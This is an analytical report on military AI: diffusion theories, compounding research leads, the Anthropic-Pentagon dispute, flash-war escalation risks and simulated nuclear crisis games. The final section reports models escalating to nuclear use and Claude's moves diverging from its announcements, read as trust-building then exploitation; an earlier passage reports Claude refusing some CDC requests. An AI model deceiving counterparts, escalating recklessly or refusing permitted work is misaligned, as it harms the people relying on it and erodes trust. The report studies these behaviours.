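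A lead in AI could help a country in more areas than a lead in speed. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), observes that models tend to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever reaches one important threshold first will probably reach many others first. A country with the best models might therefore gain in science and trade even if its commanders decided no faster than before. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reads the Pentagon's January strategy as making AI "a central pillar of national power", in this broader sense that includes industry and diplomacy.

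### Who gains from a new technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz explains how quickly military innovations spread by looking at how much they cost and how far an armed force has to reorganise to use them. One of his main cases is the aircraft carrier. Britain built the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies reorganised more around naval aviation and overtook the British navy. Many countries have since been rich enough to buy a carrier, but very few have learned to run a large one, with its pilots, mechanics, escorts and supply ships.

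AI decision tools cost little compared with an aircraft carrier, so Horowitz's theory predicts that they will spread fast and that any lasting advantage will go to forces that change how they work. In a 2018 article, he expected military AI to spread faster the more it resembled civilian AI, and the language models in Maven are closely related to commercial chatbots. If he is right, getting each new model within 30 days matters less than whether a headquarters still sends the model's reports through five offices.

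Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, focuses more on whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries strengthens a country more than inventing it first. Before the First World War, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes this to the wider spread of machine-based manufacturing in the United States, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers.

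Ding's theory implies that the country that gets useful AI models into the most repair shops, ports and factories would have the advantage, even if another country has the best model. A rival with slightly worse software but far more people able to use it could become more powerful. But his theory is about growth over decades, and little of it applies to a war that lasts six weeks.

Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military strategy (not the journalist who reported on ECHOTRIBBLE), argues in *Military Power* (2004) that skill matters more than technology. He writes that since about 1918 the armies that survived modern firepower have been those that spread out, used cover, kept reserves and coordinated infantry with artillery. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines after years of stalemate, and Biddle credits their method of attack and the weakness of the British defence more than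 any new weapon. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans facing them, but lost hundreds of tanks against a deep and well-hidden defence.

Biddle's theory predicts that faster targeting will devastate an enemy who stays in the open but do much less damage to one who hides well. The Iran war fits this fairly closely. American forces sank nearly all of Iran's regular navy, which was hard to hide, but many of Iran's missiles, small boats and mines seem to have survived. However, Biddle wrote about land battles, and a fleet crossing open water has nowhere to hide, so speed could matter a great deal at sea even if his theory is right.

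Daniels and Chang compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. Before it, a state's military strength depended mostly on how many people it could arm. Afterwards, factories, steel and oil mattered as well, and states could get richer by raising productivity instead of conquering their neighbours. They expect AI, like industrialisation, to create new elements of power, such as computing capacity, make old ones more or less important, and change what states compete for. They warn against treating AI as a race in which whoever uses it most and soonest wins.

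Daniels and Chang expect population size to matter less as machines take over routine mental work, which could help countries with ageing populations. This effect may be more important than speed. The staff savings credited to Maven are an example. A country short of young recruits might value them even if decisions were no faster.

A government with an extra billion dollars would spend it differently depending on which theory it followed. Horowitz's theory implies reorganising headquarters, Ding's implies training technicians, and Biddle's implies holding exercises against a clever opponent. Daniels and Chang would probably choose chips and scientists. None of them would put speeding up commanders' decisions first.

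### What a rival could copy

The models are the easiest part to copy. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models were American, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were Chinese and some months behind. An army that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no company's permission and can't lose access in a dispute. Open-weight models help smaller states as well as China, and they make a good model easier to get each year.

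A lead of a few months is also easy to waste. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July. If the Pentagon takes nine months to put the model to use and the Chinese military takes three, both militaries would start using them in October. (These numbers are invented.) The Pentagon's 30-day rule is meant to prevent such a delay, but staff need more than access to a model. An American official said in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems, partly because the official could not connect GenAI.mil to an email inbox. If that experience is typical, many staff would gain more from better-connected software than from a better model.

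Computing capacity is harder to copy. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that there are more than five million AI chips in the United States. Daniels and Chang noted in 2021 that the United States and its allies held most of the technology needed to make the most advanced chips. A rival short of chips may still be able to train one good model, but the shortage limits how many agents it can run at once. Agents watching every port and airfield all day need much more computing capacity than a chatbot answering a few questions.

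But chips in commercial data centres aren't automatically available to an army. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring the time a government would need to redirect them in an emergency, a delay they call Compute Mobilization Latency. If a country has ten times as many chips as its enemy but needs four months to make them secure enough for secret work, the extra chips won't help it in a six-week war.

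Classified data, such as years of sonar recordings of a particular class of submarine, may give the longest lead because nobody can download it. Kuang Lasheng, the Chinese military researcher, made a similar point about American targeting in Iran. But data goes out of date, as it would if the submarines got quieter propellers. In Minab, an old record of a building was worse than none. Annett and Giordano add that armed forces come to depend on the integrity of their data and models, which gives enemies something new to corrupt. A state that relies on speed more than its rivals also has more to lose from such an attack.

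Staff take years to train, and the United States is weaker in this respect than its technology would suggest. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well the forces absorb it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, likewise argue that adopting AI broadly matters more than fielding the most advanced system first. They report that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight companies cleared to supply AI on its most secret networks, without a matching increase in the people and facilities that test the companies' models. They also say it missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects, although it had launched Agent Network in June.

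Their most useful point is that if nobody has found out where a model fails, its users may trust it too much, or stop trusting it after its first bad mistake. A force that skips six weeks of testing could therefore spend the next year with software its officers ignore.

### Could a small lead grow?

All this assumes that rivals keep moving at roughly the same pace. Some writers expect the leader to pull away instead, because AI can help build better AI. Pruet and colleagues cite two well-known essays, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, which argue that even a small initial lead could become decisive.

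Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one. The American lab completes a model that doubles the speed of its research, and six months later a second model doubles the speed again. The Chinese lab builds equivalent models, six months after the American lab builds each of its own. The table measures progress in months of work at the original pace.

| Time | American lab | Chinese lab | Gap |
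|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| After 6 months | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| After 12 months | 36 | 12 | 24 |

The Chinese lab stays six months behind the American lab, but after a year the gap in capability has quadrupled. A six-month lag could therefore mean facing an opponent with much better technology. A lag of months is reassuring only if progress stays fairly steady.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs, so some acceleration is plausible. It is much less certain that the doublings would continue. Experiments need chips and time, and the formula that limited the gain from faster military decisions applies here too. If 60 percent of a research cycle is spent on experiments that AI can't shorten, making everything else instant would speed up the research only about 1.7 times. The follower can also take shortcuts by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, training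 on its public models' answers and avoiding its failed experiments.

Pruet and colleagues describe two extremes, steady improvement in AI and abrupt jumps, and a third possibility in which AI becomes extraordinarily good in a few areas, such as cyber operations. An abrupt jump would be the most dangerous for the country that is behind, because waiting could leave it helpless.

Even if a lead in AI compounds, a lead in decision speed can't compound for long, because a staff that already decides in one minute gains very little by deciding in one second. The larger gains would come from what the AI discovers. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. Ten years of work would then bring a century's worth of progress, perhaps enough to find nuclear-armed submarines that depend on staying hidden. A country with that technology would have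 gained a great deal of power, even if its admirals still took hours to make decisions.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The American government doesn't own the models its lead depends on. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's version of Claude came with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. The terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through the software or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

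In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

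Both positions are partly reasonable. An elected government has a much better claim than a company to decide how a country fights, and a commander needs to know before a battle what the software is for. But a manufacturer knows where its product fails, and nobody expects a truck maker to sell a truck for a load that would break its axle. The surveillance restriction is harder to defend as engineering advice because it concerns what Anthropic thinks the law should forbid as well as what Claude can do.

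On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it didn't, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might enable spying or sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon formally made the designation in early March.

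### The rulings so far

Hegseth had acted against Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each action in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The government will probably appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

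A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law, two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government could simply stop buying Claude, and that it usually reserves such labels for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

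Katsas's worry has some basis, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Anthropic couldn't switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, though, because it has no access to the model once it is running on a classified network. Another company's model could also refuse requests, so the risk is a stronger reason to test every model before relying on it than to blacklist one supplier.

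The case is still open. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop on 21 October that seventeen former officials supported the company and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

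### Replacing Claude

When the dispute began, Claude was the only leading model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. These networks have strict protections, so connecting a new model takes a lot of work. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying he couldn't just "turn on a few other models that easily". Other companies had also built Claude into their military products.

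Trump had allowed six months for the change, until the end of August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried a BBC report, reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The change therefore took a little over seven months, which is quick for the Pentagon but longer than the main American campaign against Iran.

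Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude. Neither man is neutral, because Palantir sells Maven, and Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memo against it. No one has published error rates for Maven before and after the change. A faster model also doesn't help much if an officer has to spend longer checking its answers.

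But if Sankar is right, speed is less likely to be a lasting advantage. Either several companies' models could do the same job, or the language model contributed less to Maven than its admirers thought. In both cases, Maven did not depend on one excellent model, so a rival whose models are some months behind could probably build something similar if it had the data and staff.

The harm may have been greater in cyber operations, where small differences between models could matter more. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications and breaks codes, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June because of the dispute. Meanwhile, Lin found that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas, which suggests that officials still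 wanted the model.

Michael called relying on one model a mistake regardless of the dispute. Having eight suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to halt military work, but the government still depends on them. If several companies objected to the same use, it would have to persuade or compel them, or build its own model. Punishing a company for refusing might discourage others from doing the same, but it might also convince some that military contracts aren't worth the trouble, as Google decided about Project Maven in 2018.

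The same dependence could give the United States power over its allies. NATO uses a version of Maven that it bought from an American company. If Washington threatened to cut off updates during a dispute over trade or troops, European governments might give way rather than rebuild their targeting system. The threat would not depend on American commanders making decisions faster than European ones.

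## Can faster decisions make wars start or spread by accident?

Faster decisions can make an unwanted war more likely if they make a surprise attack more rewarding, leave less time to check an alarm, or let software or junior commanders decide the next move. They can also make war less likely if leaders use the time they save for checking. No known war has started because machines reacted too quickly, so the evidence consists of simple models, Cold War false alarms and comparisons with other fast systems, such as stock markets.

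### A greater reward for striking first

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the danger with a burglary in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). A householder takes a gun downstairs at night and finds a burglar who is also armed. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

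Suppose two countries are in a crisis. Each would suffer no damage if peace held, 100 units of damage if the other side struck first, and 60 if it struck first itself, because some enemy missiles would survive and hit back. A leader who sees a 30 percent chance that the other side will attack expects 30 units of damage on average from waiting, so he waits. Striking looks better only when the chance exceeds 60 percent. If faster targeting lets either side destroy most of the other's launchers before they move, the damage from striking first drops to 20 units and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

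| Chance that the other side attacks | Average cost of waiting | Better choice if striking costs 60 | Better choice if striking costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | Wait | Wait |
| 30% | 30 | Wait | Strike |
| 70% | 70 | Strike | Strike |

Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), called this threshold the "critical risk". If peace costs nothing, the formula is

critical risk = cost of striking first / cost of being struck first

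Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, cautioned that every warning system sometimes produces ambiguous signs of attack. When the critical risk is low, these signs can make a strike look rational.

Speed can also raise the threshold, because the threshold is a ratio. If faster warning lets a country get its bombers into the air and cuts its loss from being struck first to 75, while its loss from striking first stays at 60, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Ellsberg favoured weapons that survive an attack, such as missile submarines. He was wary of putting fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe, because they would threaten the Soviet Union if America struck first but would be easy to destroy if it didn't. A targeting system that relies on a few satellites and data centres could have the same fault.

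Schelling found that when both sides calculate calmly and know the odds, their fears don't multiply as they seem to in the burglary. Suppose each country has a known 10 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Neither has reason to strike under either threshold above, and since both can work this out, neither needs to worry that the other will strike out of fear. If the known chance is 30 percent and the threshold is 20, both attack at once. Small changes in speed could therefore make no difference for years, until one pushes the chance past the threshold and both sides attack. But if people shoot because they are nervous, not because they have calculated, each side's fear does increase the other's.

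Real leaders have more choices and know less than the leaders in this model. It assumes one decision-maker on each side who compares average losses, can assign a probability to an enemy attack, and must either strike or wait. He can't scatter his launchers, phone his opponent or look again in an hour. The model also assumes that striking leads to the same losses whether or not the enemy was about to attack. But if the enemy's missiles have already left, a strike hits empty launchers and saves little.

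AI also seems unlikely to achieve a fall from 60 to 20 soon against a large nuclear power. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the attacker would have to track mobile launchers across a whole country at once, pass their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines are harder still, because underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. In Iran, about 100 missile launchers may have survived weeks of bombing. If they had carried nuclear weapons, the attack would have been catastrophic for the attacker.

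Fear of a first strike can do harm even if the strike would fail. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that unjustified worries about such a strike could make states quick to use force.

In conventional war, a surprise attack can give the attacker a large advantage without destroying all the enemy's forces. For example, cratering the runways before the enemy's aircraft take off can ground those aircraft, even if most survive. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer expect autonomous swarms to make striking first more tempting, because they would be cheap, risk no pilots and attack from many directions at once. Both belong to a group that campaigns for limits on robotic weapons. Their argument is strongest where the defender has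 no swarm or other good defence. Striking first may gain much less if both sides have many cheap interceptors.

### Less time to check a warning

One night in September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov knew the satellite system was new and didn't trust it. He also thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar crews told him they saw nothing. He later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50, but he told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as the flash of launches. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told this story on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025.

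Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm, so nobody can be sure that he prevented a war. But his case shows how much even a few minutes can matter. Suppose a leader hears an alarm and puts the chance of a real attack at 50 percent. As in the example above, he would wait if his threshold for striking were 60 percent and strike if it were 20 percent. He then calls a radar station that misses one real attack in ten but never gives a false alarm. If the radar detects nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 9 percent, and he waits under either threshold. If the call takes five minutes and he thinks he has only four, he has to decide based on the 50 percent estimate.

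Altmann and Sauer put the flight time of a nuclear ballistic missile at about 10 to 30 minutes. A leader who plans to launch on warning, firing his own missiles before the enemy's warheads can destroy them, may have even less time to decide. Faster targeting could add to this pressure. If he believes the enemy can find and hit his mobile launchers minutes after they leave cover, he may feel he has to fire their missiles as soon as they come out.

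Fear can also make the alarms less reliable. Schelling described a warning system that has to tell attacking planes from seagulls. For a given budget, a system that misses fewer planes will mistake more seagulls for planes. A frightened government will accept more false alarms to avoid missing an attack, which makes it more likely to strike by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and adjusts its own system in the same way, so even two calm, rational governments can end up in the same spiral as the nervous householder and the burglar.

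A current AI model could notice, as Petrov did, that five missiles would be an odd surprise attack, but Scharre questions how reliably it would do so. There is no record of real nuclear surprise attacks to train or test it on, so its makers would have to rely on simulations. Bad reports could also mislead it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system to estimate how likely an American surprise attack was, using signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. According to Scharre, the KGB rewarded its officers for sending in reports, and they filled the system with worthless ones.

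People also mistake real attacks for false alarms, as an officer with Petrov's doubts could have done. The case is a good argument for giving people time and an independent source to check, but a weaker one for trusting anyone's instinct.

### Automated systems that react to one another

Suppose two navies fly swarms of armed drones near each other during a crisis. Sunlight flashes off the sea, and the first navy's software classifies it as a rocket launch. Its drones scatter, and some turn towards the other swarm. The second navy's software classifies the turn as an attack and jams the first swarm's radios. The first swarm is programmed to defend itself if it loses contact under threat, so it fires. The exchange might take a few seconds, and every program would have followed its instructions.

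Altmann and Sauer describe this kind of accident, with the same flash of sunlight. They argue that nobody could find the problem by testing beforehand, because the outcome depends on how two secret systems interact. Each navy could still catch some faults, but not all, by testing its drones against its best guess at the enemy's software.

Harmless versions of this have already happened. In 2011, the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon rose to $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. As a hypothetical example, suppose one program always charges slightly less than its rival, while the other always charges 25 percent more. A $50 book would reach $23.7 million after about 60 rounds. In the real case, nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually intervened.

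In the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs sold to one another faster than people could follow, and about $1 trillion in market value disappeared, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, helped stop the fall, and regulators later added them for individual stocks. Scharre warned in Foreign Policy (2018) that armed forces could produce a "flash war", a rapid unintended escalation between automated systems, with no circuit breakers to stop it.

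### Where the market comparison fails

A share can lose most of its value in a second because trading it only changes a computer record, whereas a fleet has to sail. Scharre himself expects an exchange of missile salvos to take hours and even a fast invasion to take days, however good the software is. The two swarms might destroy each other in a minute, but somebody would then have to send more drones, which would usually give a commander time to ask what happened. Leaders can also pause during a fast war, as President Trump did more than once in the war with Iran.

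In other respects war is more dangerous than a market. An exchange can halt all its traders at once, but no authority can make two armies stop, and a country that stops firing alone may fear that its enemy will use the pause to attack. Exchanges were also able to cancel many of the most extreme trades after the 2010 crash, whereas a government can't undo the sinking of a ship.

A flash war that runs from the first shot to defeat without any human decision therefore seems unlikely outside cyberspace. A more plausible danger is a clash that lasts a few seconds and leaves 200 sailors dead, with neither government able to explain it. Leaders would then have hours to decide, but they would be under great pressure to retaliate, and each side might assume that the other had meant to attack. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, imagined a flash war of this sort between the United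 States and China. In their story, neither side uses fully autonomous weapons, and leaders authorise the nuclear exchange themselves. The story is fiction, not evidence that such a war is likely, but it shows that an escalation may not be deliberate in any useful sense just because a person approved the final step.

### Giving away authority for fear of being too slow

The political scientist Michael Horowitz described another route to accidental war in a 2019 article. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk, he focused on two connected effects that autonomous weapons may have, faster operations and less human control over choices in battle. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his warning that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose faster as well as win faster.

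Suppose a government needs 20 minutes to approve a missile launch, and learns that its rival's new targeting system would let the rival destroy its headquarters in 12. Its leaders might try to shorten the approval process and, if they can't get below 12 minutes, may authorise local commanders to fire under certain conditions. Planners call this pre-delegation. The rival finds out, concludes that it may have less warning than it thought, and does the same. More people on both sides can now start a war, even though neither government wants to attack.

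The danger grows with the number of people who hold this authority. If 20 commanders each have a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one fires is about 18 percent. A local commander may also see only his own radar, while headquarters can compare many sources.

A government could delegate to software for the same reason. Altmann and Sauer cite Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would let machines make decisions only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to hand over authority, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. If each side expects the other to delegate first, both could end up doing so even if neither wants to.

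The Soviet Union designed a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, to allow retaliation if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and try to reach the General Staff. If nobody replied, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. One argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure his forces will retaliate even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. That benefit depends on the system never mistaking other events, such as an earthquake combined with a communications failure, for a nuclear attack.

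Horowitz expects countries to take such risks mainly when they doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States. An American lead in speed could therefore make America less safe by frightening a weaker opponent into automating.

### How speed could make a crisis safer

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide how to respond. Suppose a missile will land in 15 minutes and analysts need eight of them to judge whether the launch is real, which leaves the leader seven. If software does the same analysis in one minute, he has 14. Horowitz argues that the extra time could let leaders think more carefully and make them less likely to strike in response to a false warning. The benefit disappears if officers insist on using the extra minutes to launch sooner, or if the enemy buys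 missiles that arrive in eight minutes.

Scharre suggests training an AI system to argue that an alarm is false. Its arguments might be that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, as once happened, or that another country had launched a research rocket. This is a sensible use of AI because it gives officers explanations they can check rather than an estimate that nobody can test. In a real attack, though, it could do harm by producing one plausible but wrong explanation after another while the missiles were on their way.

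Better surveillance can also make surprise attacks harder. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence saw the preparations and shared what it knew with European allies. Scharre treats this as solid evidence that transparency works against surprise attacks. It is good evidence that governments can see an army gathering, but Russia invaded anyway. Transparency is better at preventing wars that start from mistaken fear than wars that a government has decided to start.

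Schelling went further and argued that a country can benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on their vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. By this logic, the United States might gain from helping a nervous rival recognise false alarms faster, as long as the help didn't also improve the rival's targeting.

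Horowitz gives a more basic reason for optimism. Armed forces want weapons that work, and leaders generally want to control whether a war grows, so both have good reason not to hand a nuclear decision to software that nobody can properly test. He served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, so he has seen its caution first-hand, but he may also overrate it. Since he left, the Pentagon has created a board that can waive many of its own testing requirements. The board shows that caution can weaken when leaders believe they are in a race, though it doesn't show that anyone would waive tests for nuclear systems.

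### When each side may be right

In a 2026 article, Horowitz tries to reconcile the two cases by comparing people's confidence in a technology with its actual performance. He describes three periods.

In the first period, people trust the technology too much. A government might rely on a new warning system that has learned mostly from simulations, or take chances in a crisis because it overestimates its surveillance. He considers this the most dangerous period, and it is when the pessimists are most likely to be right.

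Using too little AI can be dangerous when the technology has improved but people no longer trust it enough, perhaps because of early accidents. During the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. In a nuclear crisis, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false.

In the third, people have learned from experience to trust the system as much as its performance warrants. They know which jobs it does well, and the optimists' case becomes much stronger.

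The scheme is useful because the same software can be dangerous in one headquarters and helpful in another. The officer who found himself accepting Maven's suggestions one after another sounds like someone in the first period. Chinese military writers worry about the second, fearing that repeated errors will make officers ignore good advice. Horowitz says there is too little evidence to measure this, and that a little distrust of a system that detects missile attacks can be healthy.

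The third period may be hard to reach for two reasons. The Pentagon wants each new commercial model within 30 days of its release, so users may still be learning one model's faults when the next arrives. Officers also learn only from events that occur. A crew that handled 50 false alarms in a decade might learn to recognise them very well, but it would still not know how the system behaves in a real nuclear attack.

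### Conventional, cyber and nuclear risks

Conventional forces are the most likely to have a deadly accident, because ships, aircraft and drones from rival states often operate close together. But they also have the most natural pauses, so a mistaken clash at sea need not become a war if both governments use the next few hours to find out what happened. There is much less time in air and missile defence, where crews may have seconds to act, or when an opening salvo could destroy an air force on the ground.

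Cyber operations resemble the stock market most closely. Scharre says that Russian attacks have knocked out Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, and he expects attackers and defenders to hand control to machines much sooner in cyber operations than elsewhere. Many mistakes there can be reversed. But a government may not know for days who attacked it, and an automatic counterattack could hit the wrong country long before then.

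Nuclear forces involve far fewer decisions, and governments guard them much more carefully. Several nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But a leader may have only minutes to decide, and one mistake could kill millions, so even a small increase in the chance of error matters.

Accidents can also spread from one kind of warfare to another. Some countries may send both conventional and nuclear orders through the same satellites and command centres. Suppose a cyber agent disables a satellite to blind an enemy's conventional missiles, but the satellite also carries nuclear warnings. The enemy's leader loses those warnings in the middle of a crisis, and he might not be able to tell whether the cause is a fault, an attack on his conventional forces or the start of a nuclear strike. His response may depend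 on how long he thinks he can wait and how many of his missiles he expects to survive if he does.

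## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

In experiments, AI models that play or advise national leaders often threaten nuclear attack and sometimes launch one. How often they launch depends heavily on the design of the test. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers in one study and in at least 93 percent of its runs in another. These experiments are useful evidence about what models choose. A leader who has only minutes to decide might ask a model what to do, but the experiments are weak evidence about the effect of speed because hardly any of them varied it.

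### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a far larger army and a leader inclined to take risks.

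On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions, border raids and battlefield nuclear strikes to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number hidden from the models, and territory shifted towards the side whose option had the higher number. A side won by gaining enough territory or by being ahead when time ran out.

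By Payne's count, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. He told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). The true number may be slightly lower, because the count includes every option ranked above a single battlefield strike, and two of those options are only threats to destroy cities.

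All-out nuclear war occurred in only three games. Gemini chose it in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and a rule meant to imitate accidents turned that move into all-out war. The rule gave each nuclear-level move a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence without conceding anything.

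Nuclear moves seldom made an opponent back down either. Opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after nuclear-level moves of all kinds, including threats. After the more severe moves that Payne counts as use, the figure was 14 or 18 percent, depending on which of his counts one takes. (His essay for King's College London's *shall we play a game* gives 25 percent for battlefield use, which seems to be a slip.)

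The game's rules probably help explain why the models did not concede. A player who made a small concession would lose territory to one who didn't, and winning did not depend on how many people died. Human players might also learn never to concede in such a game.

The models often didn't do what they had announced. When the stakes were low, Claude's moves matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the scale, which includes nuclear threats and the first nuclear strikes, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time. Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust when the stakes were low and then exploiting it. The pattern fits that interpretation, but Claude could also have chosen stronger moves under pressure without having planned to deceive. Gemini's moves matched its announcements only half the time at all levels, so its opponents trusted it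 less.

In Payne's most dramatic example, GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for restraint by turn 18, then launched a nuclear campaign on turn 19, when Gemini expected a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 truthfully announced the campaign on the turn it struck, but both sides moved at once, so Gemini could not see the announcement in time. The attack looks at least as much like a sudden change of course as a trap.

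### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and reached nuclear use in only 17 percent of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached nuclear use in every one.

In one game, two countries were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get them all. On turn 15 GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a battlefield nuclear weapon and won. Claude, by contrast, won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but lost four of six with one. It escalated about as far in both. Claude had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2, which then stopped holding back.

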